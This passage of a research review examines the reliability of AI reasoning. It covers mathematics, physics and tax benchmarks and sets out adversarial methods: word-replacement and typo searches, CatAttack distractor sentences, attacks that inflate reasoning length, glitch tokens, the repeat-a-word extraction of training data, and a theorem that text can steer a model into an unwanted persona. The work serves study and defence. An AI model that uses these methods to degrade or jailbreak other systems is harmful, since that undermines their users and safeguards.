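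A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a correct derivation. When Tier 4 launched, models had solved three problems, but they had relied on correct assumptions they had not justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, told reporters that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

### Humanity's Last Exam and research physics

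Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects than FrontierMath. Its organisers rejected questions that models could answer, which distorts measurements of calibration as well as accuracy. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 70% confident on each of 100 questions and answers 70 correctly. If the organisers discard those 70, only the 30 wrong answers remain, each given with 70% confidence, and the model looks badly overconfident.

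Humanity's Last Exam also gives no points for "I don't know" and deducts none for a wrong answer, as do eight of the other nine benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. A model with a 3% chance of being right therefore scores best by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, which is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. If GPT-4o had answered every question, the 50% rule would have turned its early score of 2.7% on the exam into about −95%, whereas answering none would have scored zero.

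*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) tests depth within one field, physics. It has 71 challenges that physicists drew from their own research, and 190 checkpoints, which are smaller tasks based on the challenges. With about 2.7 checkpoints per challenge, a model that solved 80% of the checkpoints would solve about 55% of the challenges if the checkpoints covered all the work and errors were independent. If that model scored well below 55% on the challenges, this would suggest that the difficulty lies in planning the work and joining its parts.

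*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) instead uses separate problems that range from advanced undergraduate to research level. The harder ones come mostly from high-energy physics and cosmology. As with FrontierMath, the harder levels can involve both rarer knowledge and longer derivations.

### Errors in tax returns

A tax return is a long calculation that needs little advanced knowledge, because the official instructions are written for ordinary taxpayers. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on returns prepared by accountants. The 26 forms have 1,847 cells, of which 1,021 are inputs. The rest depend on other cells, in chains up to 30 steps long.

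When the models filled in the returns directly, they got most cells right, but most returns had at least one wrong cell and so counted as incorrect.

| Model | Correct cells | Correct returns | Correct returns with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.2% | 38% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 40% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 40% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 6% | not reported |

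Astra completed only 38% of the returns, although it had solved nearly all of a research mathematics benchmark. The two tests differ in many ways, including the tools available, but the contrast shows that a subject's obscurity does not reliably predict where a model will fail. The gain from web search suggests that missing facts caused some of the errors even here.

The errors cluster within returns, partly because wrong values carry forward into later cells and partly because some returns are harder than others. If each cell were independently correct with probability 83.2%, a return with 20 cells would be entirely correct only 2.5% of the time. Because wrong values carry forward, cell accuracy is also not the same as step accuracy.

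Han and colleagues also had models translate the forms into programs, with one function per cell. In the programs for tax year 2024, GPT-5.5 made a mistake in the refund function, which involves four operations. A repair process failed to fix the mistake, so every return with a refund was wrong. As a result, only 35.3% of returns were correct, although 91.4% of cells were.

GPT-5.5's errors were concentrated in cells at the end of long calculation chains. Han and colleagues interpret this as intermediate mistakes accumulating. But a program doesn't make new arithmetic mistakes as it runs. If these errors came from the programs, a simpler explanation is that cells later in a chain depend on more functions. If 1% of functions are wrong at random, a cell that depends on a chain of 30 has a 26% chance of relying on at least one wrong function. The formulas at the end of a chain may also be harder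 to write. The analysis covers only one model and doesn't separate these causes.

Programs still improved accuracy. For tax year 2025, Astra's first translation into a program gave correct results for 95% of returns, compared with 38% when it answered directly. The comparison is inexact because the published percentages imply that the researchers used 40 returns for the programs and 50 for the direct answers.

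The answer key had errors here too. Han and colleagues compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference versions and found seven that differed. Six were the model's mistakes, but in the seventh the reference was wrong. It listed $400,000 for widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000.

### Research mathematics written by AI

The strongest evidence against a fixed limit on technical depth is the new mathematics that models produced in 2026. OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack* reports that there had been little or no progress on the problems for at least a decade. The results included new upper limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and a construction of non-sofic groups, which settled a central question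 in group theory. The model found the arguments, and OpenAI's researchers used it to prepare the manuscripts.

Each of the ten results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The computer checks only the proof of the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* and adds that the results looked good so far. He also quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved the existence of non-sofic groups in ordinary chat sessions, which suggests that older models could already do some of this work when asked the right question.

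In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and OpenAI says its proof constructs a case in which they do. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026), an unreleased model more capable than Astra took 88 hours, running as up to 10,000 agents that wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between groups of agents. The company released a Lean proof so that outsiders could check the result. ETV Bharat also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who commented mainly on what people lose when a machine finds the way to a solution for them.

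These results show that a system can produce a long, correct argument in a very specialised field. They don't measure its step accuracy, because a team with a proof checker can discard any number of failed attempts. They don't measure its success rate either. Finding the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices, but an OpenAI researcher said the company had also tried other major problems without success.

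In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four systems solved none. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 for their interest and difficulty from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. By then AI systems had solved several Erdős problems, so the easier ones were less likely to remain.

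## Wrong answers from irrelevant text and small changes of wording

Adding an irrelevant sentence, changing a number or replacing a word can make even a short question about ordinary things harder for a model. Researchers first tested changes they had not chosen for their effect, and later built programs that search for the most damaging ones.

### Irrelevant sentences, new numbers and reordered premises

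Most of the early experiments altered school-level word problems from GSM8K. In 2023 Freda Shi and co-authors created GSM-IC by adding an irrelevant sentence to such problems. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) recounts that accuracy fell substantially, even on problems the models had solved in their original form. GSM-Plus (2024) included irrelevant sentences on the same topic as the problem, which lowered the accuracy of larger and more advanced models too.

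In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, such as "X buys a packs of b pencils and gives away c of them". The names and numbers in a template can change without changing the steps of the solution. The researchers, most of them at Apple, filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each, which they ran on 25 models.

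New numbers lowered accuracy more than new names did. Scores also varied between the 50 tests, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, but this is no more than chance would produce. If a model has an 80% chance of getting any version of a question right, its scores on 100-question tests have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 tests will typically differ by about 18. The important result is that a model can solve one version of a problem and fail another that needs the same steps. Random sampling of tokens can't explain this, because the models always picked the most probable token.

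Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on the typical new test, often by more than one standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. The original numbers might also happen to be easier, which would raise every model's score. However, the drop was negligible for Llama 3 8B, a small model whose score could have fallen much further, so easier numbers are probably not the whole explanation. The drop was also negligible for GPT-4o.

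The largest effect came from adding a clause that looks relevant but isn't. A problem about the cost of six notebooks might mention that two of them have blue covers, and a model might then subtract 2. Accuracy fell for all the leading models tested, by up to 65%. Showing the models solved examples with similar irrelevant clauses did not fix this.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. They also point out that problems of this kind normally contain only the information needed to solve them. A model trained on thousands of such problems could learn that every number has a use, as schoolchildren do. The experiment shows that the models relied on this convention where it didn't hold, but not what they could do if they had learned not to rely on it.

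The order of information in a problem also affects accuracy. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), Xinyun Chen and co-authors gave models logic problems made of facts and if-then rules. The models did best when the rules came in the order the proof uses them. Shuffling the rules doesn't change the logic, but it lowered accuracy by more than 30% in some cases, because a model then has to search the whole list for the next rule it needs instead of reading them in sequence. Accuracy also fell when the researchers reordered the sentences of GSM8K problems.

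### Consistency on easy questions

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests recent models on questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 prompts combine text with an image and the other 228 contain only text.

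The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or code.

The main measure, family pass⁴, gives credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct, with four attempts on each of its four prompts. If a model got cᵢ of its six answers to prompt i right, the standard formula for pass^k implies a family score of

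C(c₁, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₂, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₃, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₄, 4)/C(6, 4)

and the model's result is the average over all families. A prompt contributes a factor of 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, and 1/15 if four are. One wrong answer among the 24 in a family therefore cuts the family's score to a third.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴. They scored 100% on family pass@4, so they could solve every family but did not always do so. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% of single attempts correct and a family pass⁴ of 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship model, had a family pass⁴ of 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 had 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models had 18.6%.

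These scores show that the failures cluster on a small number of prompts. If Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on every attempt, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. Its actual result is much higher because it made no errors on most families.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to misreading images. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols. The exam's headline figure is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems, because a model can misread the colour of a letter and still reason correctly from the wrong colour.

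Kelly and colleagues also filtered these easy questions. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would look absurd to a human reader. This makes the exam slightly adversarial, so models are probably more reliable on everyday questions than 85.8% implies. The filter is mild, though, because a single error in 20 attempts was enough for a question to pass.

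### Searching for one damaging word

An automated search proposes small changes to a question, tries them on a model and keeps those that produce a wrong answer. *MSCR* (2025) describes a search that replaces one word of a mathematics problem at a time. It takes its candidates from three places:

- words whose vectors in the model's own vocabulary table are close to that of the original word
- synonyms in WordNet, a dictionary of word relations
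- words that a second language model considers likely in the gap left by the original word

The program puts each candidate into the question and asks the target model to solve it. The program stops at the first answer that differs from the correct one. Another commercial model then checks that the answer is wrong for the altered question.

The researchers ran the search on 12 openly available models, using GSM8K and the harder problem set MATH500. The table shows accuracy before and after the search for four of the models.

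| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.4% | 75.6% | 93.0% | 79.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.7% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 78.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.1% | 57.5% | 81.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 54.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The largest drops were 49.9 points on GSM8K, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and 35.4 points on MATH500, for Gemma 2 9B. The models also wrote longer answers to the altered questions.

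Some of this loss would occur even if the new words had no effect. The models chose their tokens partly at random, and the search gave them many chances to answer wrongly. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of getting a problem wrong however it is worded. If the search tries 150 versions, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 26%. The "before" column gives accuracy on one attempt, but the "after" column requires a correct answer on every version tried, which is closer to pass^k. A fair comparison would also include 150 attempts at the original question.

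Questions that the search had found using other models also lowered the accuracy of two commercial models, so randomness can't fully explain the drops. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 15.9 points for OpenAI's o3 and 17.2 for GPT-4o. On MATH500, it fell by 6.8 and 7.8 points. Researchers call this effect transfer, and it lets an attacker search on a cheap open model and then use the resulting questions against an expensive closed one.

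But some replacements may have changed the problem, which would also produce this pattern. Words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, and the paper says that the candidates can include antonyms. If "more" became "fewer", the original answer would no longer be correct, and o3 would lose a point for solving the new problem correctly. That would explain why o3 lost nearly as much as GPT-4o, although o3 is much better at mathematics. It would also explain why both lost more on GSM8K, whose problems depend on everyday words, than on MATH500, whose problems rely more on symbols. The second check by a commercial model should catch such changes, but it may miss some.

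Models also make real mistakes of the opposite kind. *MSCR* cites 2025 work by Huang and co-authors, who edited problems so that they looked almost the same but needed a fundamentally different solution. Accuracy dropped significantly, which suggests that the models were following the solution to the familiar version.

### Typing errors and sentences that work on any problem

Typing errors are less likely to change a problem's meaning. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024), Gan and co-authors wrote a program that finds the words that most influence the answer, tries typing errors in them and keeps the most harmful ones. The accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 38.6% with one altered character and to 19.2% with eight. Mistral-7B was a weak model even in 2024, but the misspelled questions also lowered the accuracy of larger commercial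 models.

Attacks that replace words or add typing errors require a new search for each question. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), by Rajeev and co-authors, instead looks for sentences that cause wrong answers when added to any mathematics problem. Their method, CatAttack, has one model propose sentences and tests them on DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to run than a reasoning model. It then tries the successful ones on DeepSeek-R1. The added sentences are unrelated to the problem, so they can't change its correct answer.

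Rajeev and co-authors report that the sentences raised the likelihood of a wrong answer by more than 300%. This increase is relative, so the practical harm depends on how often the model failed without them. A model whose error rate rose from 1% to 4% would still be right 96% of the time. The increase matters more when a long calculation uses the model hundreds of times, or when an attacker can put text into many questions at once.

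### Right answers with spoiled reasoning

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, searched for changes that leave the answer correct but make the reasoning wrong. They had the model state its answer first and then explain it. Their program inserts random tokens into the question and replaces them step by step to maximise

L_c − λL_a

L_c measures how far the model's predictions for the explanation have moved from the original explanation, and L_a does the same for the answer. The weight λ corrects for the difference in length between the explanation and the answer. The program uses gradients to decide which inserted tokens to replace and with what. The gradients estimate how much each possible token would change this score. One language model checks that the question still means the same, and another checks whether the new explanation is wrong. The researchers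 also tried a version that shifts the vectors representing the question without changing its words.

In one example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons, and the altered question also contains a meaningless fragment. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs first gave the correct total of 16. In its explanation, the model treated the fragment as the name of another child with 2 balloons and reached 18, then wrote that this did not match its answer.

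Such mismatches were more common on multi-step and commonsense questions than on logic questions, and some of the altered questions also caused them in GPT models. Jiang and colleagues take the results as evidence that answers and reasoning are only loosely connected. But the models wrote their answers before their explanations, so a wrong explanation could not change the answer. The researchers chose this order to study the reasoning alone, because in the usual order bad reasoning often leads to a bad answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations written after an answer are fragile, but it provides little evidence about a chain of thought that comes before the answer.

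### Distraction and the number of steps

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant text does more harm to questions with more steps. They created a set of artificial word problems called GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context), varying both the amount of irrelevant text and the number of steps. To make each problem, a program first draws a graph of quantities that depend on one another. It picks out the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, adds others that don't affect it, and turns the whole graph into sentences in random order.

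In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, which makes 4, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by 5 to keep the numbers small, so the answer, the number of meat markets, is 1 instead of 16. One irrelevant sentence gives the number of supermarkets on another campus. Another, more tempting sentence defines the number of seafood shops as the sum of the three quantities that matter.

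The problems took 2 to 5 steps to solve and contained 1 to 15 irrelevant quantities, with 100 problems for each combination. The test covered six models, of which Grok-3-Beta and GPT-4.1 were the most capable. The main score, which Yang and colleagues call step accuracy, is really task accuracy, because it counts a solution as correct only if every equation in it is right. The table gives the results on five-step problems, and its last column shows the per-step accuracy that would produce those results if errors were independent.

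| Model | One irrelevant quantity | Fifteen | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-Beta | 43% | 19% | 84%, falling to 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 2% | 76%, falling to 46% |

Yang and colleagues report that irrelevant text does more harm on longer problems. They fit the error rate to a power of m, the number of irrelevant quantities:

error rate ∝ m^δ

For Grok-3-Beta, δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to about 0.49 on five-step problems. The second value doesn't match the scores in the table. With δ = 0.49, going from 1 irrelevant quantity to 15 would multiply the error rate by 3.8. But Grok's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.13. The published δ may refer to another of the study's scores, such as the one that measures whether the model used the right quantities, regardless of its arithmetic.

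Distraction would reduce accuracy more on longer problems even if it did the same harm to every step. If Grok's accuracy per step also fell from 84% to 72% on two-step problems, its task accuracy would fall from 71% to 51%. It would lose 28% of the solutions it would otherwise get right, compared with 56% on five-step problems. Showing that each step becomes more sensitive in a longer chain would require evidence that the drop in accuracy per step grows with the number of steps.

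The final answers degraded less than the solutions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict format that the models had learned from examples in the prompt. Chance probably contributes too, because with only five possible answers, a wrong derivation ends in the right one about a fifth of the time. If 19% of derivations are correct and the rest end in a random answer, 35% of the answers will be correct.

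Mirzadeh and colleagues made harder versions of GSM-Symbolic by adding clauses that the solution needs, so the problems became longer without becoming more distracting. Average accuracy fell for all models, and scores varied more between tests with different names and numbers. The greater variation follows from the lower average, so these results also leave open whether models become more sensitive to wording on longer problems. On a 100-question test, the standard deviation due to chance is 2.2 points for a model with 95% accuracy and 4 points for one with 80%.

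In the word-replacement search, however, all four models in the earlier table lost less accuracy on MATH500 than on the easier GSM8K. This doesn't prove that hard problems are less sensitive, because MATH500 has fewer everyday words to replace. Overall, the experiments show that irrelevant text reduces accuracy more when a solution has more steps, and ordinary compounding of errors is enough to explain this.

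### Ambiguous questions, human errors and newer models

Some of the altered questions may be unfair, because an added clause can suggest a different reading of a problem and a replaced word can change its meaning. This objection is strongest for the word-replacement search, which keeps only changes that produce an unexpected answer. It is weaker for GSM-Symbolic's changes of names and numbers, because the researchers checked ten versions of each template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

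Humanity's First Exam is even less open to the objection, because each seed question has an answer that at least three of four human raters gave independently. A few faulty questions could still remain. With 136 families, each family that a model can't pass because of a wrong answer key lowers the model's score by 0.7 points, and Astra lost only 7.6 points in total.

People also make mistakes when irrelevant information surrounds a question. Yang and colleagues cite the flanker task, a psychological test from 1974 in which people respond to a symbol in the middle of a row and ignore the ones on either side. More distracting symbols make them slower and less accurate. On Humanity's First Exam, whose questions were chosen for being easy for people, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, while the best models scored 96% to 98%.

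This doesn't show that people are less consistent. A rater who carelessly miscounts the mugs once might count correctly on the next attempt or after a reminder to look again. A fair comparison would have the same person answer all four versions of a question four times, but the published human figure covers only one attempt. People and models may also fail on different questions. A tired reader might skip a word, but probably wouldn't mistake a meaningless fragment for a child with balloons.

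Whether newer models have closed the gap depends on the kind of change. Training models to reason did not solve the problem at first. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which covers research up to June 2025, concludes that reasoning models were often at least as vulnerable as other models. It cites two studies in which they were worse at recognising questions that have no answer, such as a problem missing a fact needed to solve it.

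By 2026, short distractions in school mathematics seemed to do little harm, judging by a test in which Aravindan and Kejriwal added unnecessary remarks to partly finished solutions. They put the remarks in the working rather than the question and did not search for the most harmful ones, so their test was easier than CatAttack. Longer distractions still affected some models, as Rodionov and colleagues found with a passage of Shakespeare.

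Kelly (2026) reports in Google's announcement, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, that leading models also made significant progress on Humanity's First Exam over the previous six months. Part of that gain could come from the same selection effect as in Humanity's Last Exam, since in May and June the researchers chose questions that models of that time got wrong. Leaked answers are a less likely cause, because 432 of the 544 prompts are private. A public competition that runs until 15 December is collecting everyday questions that current models get wrong. According to Rojas, the winning entries should help shape future versions of the exam, which would again select for the weaknesses of the latest models.

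## Inputs that push a model out of its usual responses

An irrelevant sentence can make a model get one answer wrong. Other inputs can make it start speaking as a different character, write text unrelated to the request, or reason for several times as long as usual.

### How training narrows a model's behaviour

A base model can continue any kind of writing, from a textbook to a ghost story. In post-training, developers use example conversations and reinforcement learning to teach it to reply as a helpful assistant. This makes one narrow range of behaviour the default but doesn't erase the rest.

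Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured where this default lies in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 different roles, then averaged its activations (internal values) over the replies for each role. The direction in which these averages differed most was almost the same in all three models. Roles such as bard and ghost were at one end, and roles such as evaluator and consultant were at the other. The default assistant was very close to the consultant end.

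The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the default assistant. Gemma's base model had nearly the same main directions, so post-training seems to have selected a region that already existed. In ordinary chats, differences between roles explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and much of the rest probably reflects the topic and wording.

### The mixture argument

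Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that post-training can't make a model safe from an unwanted behaviour unless it removes that behaviour completely. They write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Suppose the unwanted behaviour is rudeness. The model then acts as if it had picked a rude author (P₋) with probability α or a polite one (P₊) with probability 1 − α, and wrote everything as that author. Once it has read some text s, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the author is the rude one:

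odds after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the text fits the rude author than the polite one. If α is one in a million and the rude author is ten times as likely as the polite one to write each sentence, the odds of the rude author start at about one in a million and grow tenfold with each sentence.

| Sentences read | Odds of the rude author | Probability |
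|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The model behaves almost normally for four sentences and has almost completely changed after eight. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would delay the change by only three sentences.

The theorem gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question. If P₋ has an average score of at most γ, which is below zero, there is a text that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

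(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Here β is a lower bound on the average log-likelihood ratio per sentence. With α at one in a million, a likelihood ratio of ten per sentence and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 7.6, which rounds up to eight sentences.

Wolf and colleagues also consider three common safeguards, which lengthen the required text but don't prevent it from working. Opening instructions to behave well increase the required length in proportion to their own length. If a developer generates n replies and keeps the best, the required length increases by ln(n)/β, so choosing from 1,000 replies adds three sentences in the example above. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the polite author. If each user message raises the odds against the polite author tenfold and each reply lowers them fivefold, the odds double every turn and take 20 turns to become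 even.

### Assumptions and objections

The argument depends on a persistently rude author, which is a stronger condition than a small chance of rudeness. Suppose a model writes a rude sentence one time in a million, at random. One rude sentence then doesn't make another more likely, so no amount of rude text changes the model's behaviour. The abstract's claim about any behaviour with a non-zero probability is therefore broader than the theorem, which applies only if the behaviour belongs to a distinct component with a fixed share α.

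The theorem also requires each new sentence to keep adding evidence. This may not hold, because a polite author can write rude text too, for example when quoting someone in a novel. After a page of such quotation, another rude line does little to distinguish the two authors. If the first sentence multiplied the odds by ten and each later sentence carried half as much evidence (on a logarithmic scale) as the one before, the odds would never rise more than a hundredfold, for example from one in a million to one in 10,000. The theorem still holds if the evidence declines more slowly. If the evidence from the kth sentence were proportional to 1/√k, 14 sentences would be enough to raise the odds from one in a million to even.

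Another assumption is that P₋ stays bad on average after any text. In real writing, rude characters sometimes apologise, and developers can train a model on conversations in which the assistant replies well to a hostile user. Such training changes what usually follows hostile text, so it could do more than reduce α. Models can also treat the same words differently depending on where they appear, as Pai and Xian found with gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. A rude user message may therefore be much weaker evidence about the next reply than a rude reply from the model.

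The theorem covers a model with fixed weights that only text can influence. It doesn't cover a separate program that screens the output, or methods that adjust the activations while the model runs. Wolf and colleagues recommend developing the latter. They also point out that limiting prompt length could protect a model if α were small enough. With a ratio of ten per sentence, an α of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would require a prompt of a thousand sentences.

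### Testing the argument on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and treated it as P₋. They then gave the original model increasing amounts of text in the copy's style and measured how far its predictions differed from the copy's.

The difference shrank steadily over the first three sentences, and the original model became disagreeable at about that point. Opening instructions to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The model was disagreeable in some replies and tried not to be in others, as one would expect from a mixture of two authors.

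The numbers match the theory less closely. The researchers estimated β at about 20, so each sentence multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. With their estimates of α, the change should have come after one or two sentences, but it took three. The copy is probably easier to tell apart from the original than a true component would be.

A similar test on the base model gave a β five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training might make unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to recognise, and so easier to bring out. Suppose post-training cuts α from 10% to one in a million, but raises the likelihood ratio per sentence from 3 to 3⁵ = 243. Reaching even odds then takes three sentences instead of two, although the behaviour was initially 100,000 times rarer.

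### Drift from the assistant character

Ordinary conversations can also move a model away from its default. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation, 100 of each and up to 15 turns long, and measured where each reply fell on the Assistant Axis. In coding and writing help, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the normal range for the assistant. They moved much further when users worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, regardless of which model played the user.

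The researchers also grouped individual messages by their effect:

- Models stayed close to the assistant after requests for a checklist or other limited task, practical how-to questions, edits to a draft, and technical questions. One technical question asked whether setting negative eigenvalues to zero and rescaling the rest would bias a reconstruction.
- Models moved away after messages that disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experiences felt like, or requested writing in a particular author's voice.

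Technical questions therefore seem unlikely to cause this kind of drift, and drift is probably not a common reason for mistakes in long derivations. However, 15 turns is short compared with the hundreds of steps in some tasks in earlier sections.

The results also bear on whether evidence builds up as assumed in the mixture argument. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. If each message added a shift to the existing position, its content should predict the movement better than this. The model seems instead to move to a position that fits the latest message. This doesn't refute the mixture argument, because one message can carry a lot of evidence, and what a user writes depends on the conversation so far.

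People also try to move models away from their default to get content that developers have trained them to withhold. Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move along the axis, which cut harmful replies to one set of such attempts by nearly 60%. With the best settings, the limit did not reduce the models' overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

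### Rare tokens and endless repetition

A single token can also produce strange behaviour if the model has hardly ever seen it. Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, separately from the model, using a smaller dataset. A string that is common in that dataset gets its own token, even if it almost never appears in the model's training text. The vector for that token then stays close to its random starting values, so the model learns almost nothing about what the token means. In the best-known case, from early 2023, users asked GPT-3 models to repeat a certain Reddit username, and the models wrote a different word.

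*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls these tokens under-trained and describes automatic ways to find them in open models, so that developers can improve the tokenizer or remove the tokens from users' input. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) analyses 7,895 of them from seven well-known models and three commercial ones. It also describes a way to detect them that uses the fact that their vectors tend to be similar. Researchers are still working on repairs for models already in use. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text into different tokens, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

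These failures may occur because the model never learned what to do with under-trained tokens. This explanation is simpler than the mixture argument, which doesn't fit well here. An under-trained token isn't typical of any particular author, so it provides little evidence for one component over another.

Repetition can also push a model out of its usual responses. In 2023 a team led by Milad Nasr reported that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word indefinitely, eventually stopped and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. Hardly any normal conversation contains hundreds of repetitions of one word, so post-training gives the model little guidance on how to continue. OpenAI later blocked such requests in ChatGPT, but that doesn't show that the underlying tendency is gone.

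### Reasoning for much longer than usual

Reasoning models normally end their chain of thought once they have an answer. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for short additions to a question that make the models reason for longer. They tested two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using 50 problems each from GSM8K and ORCA, two collections of mathematics word problems. The table shows the models' average chain-of-thought length and accuracy when they always picked the most probable token.

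| Model | Problems | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | GSM8K | 574 | 1,914 | 70% | 92% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | ORCA | 344 | 1,575 | 82% | 80% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 169 | 1,531 | 82% | 88% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | ORCA | 379 | 1,459 | 86% | 88% |

The chains of thought became three to nine times as long. For Llama on GSM8K, the time per answer rose from 22 to 55 seconds, and the energy used almost tripled. Neither ten random tokens nor a sentence about sleeping cats from the CatAttack study had this effect on GSM8K, and the cat sentence also left accuracy about the same.

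Accuracy did not suffer, so the main harm is the cost of the extra computing. With 50 problems, a two-point change is only one problem, but Llama solved 11 more problems on GSM8K, which is hard to attribute to chance. The models' original chains of thought were short, so at least some of the additional reasoning was probably useful. The same additions could do more harm if an output limit cuts the model off before it answers.

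The search needs access to the model's weights. Si and colleagues report that the inputs also lengthened the reasoning of larger models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all of which are now old. Rodionov and colleagues found that a passage of Shakespeare can halve the length of a chain of thought. Together, these results suggest that irrelevant text can either lengthen or shorten a model's reasoning.

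### Slipping back into a strong habit

A model can also fail by returning to a habit it has been instructed to suppress. Psychologists use the Stroop task, which dates from the 1930s, to study how people suppress such habits. A person might see the word "red" in blue ink and have to say "blue". People take longer when the word and the ink don't match because reading is so automatic, but they remain accurate even on long lists.

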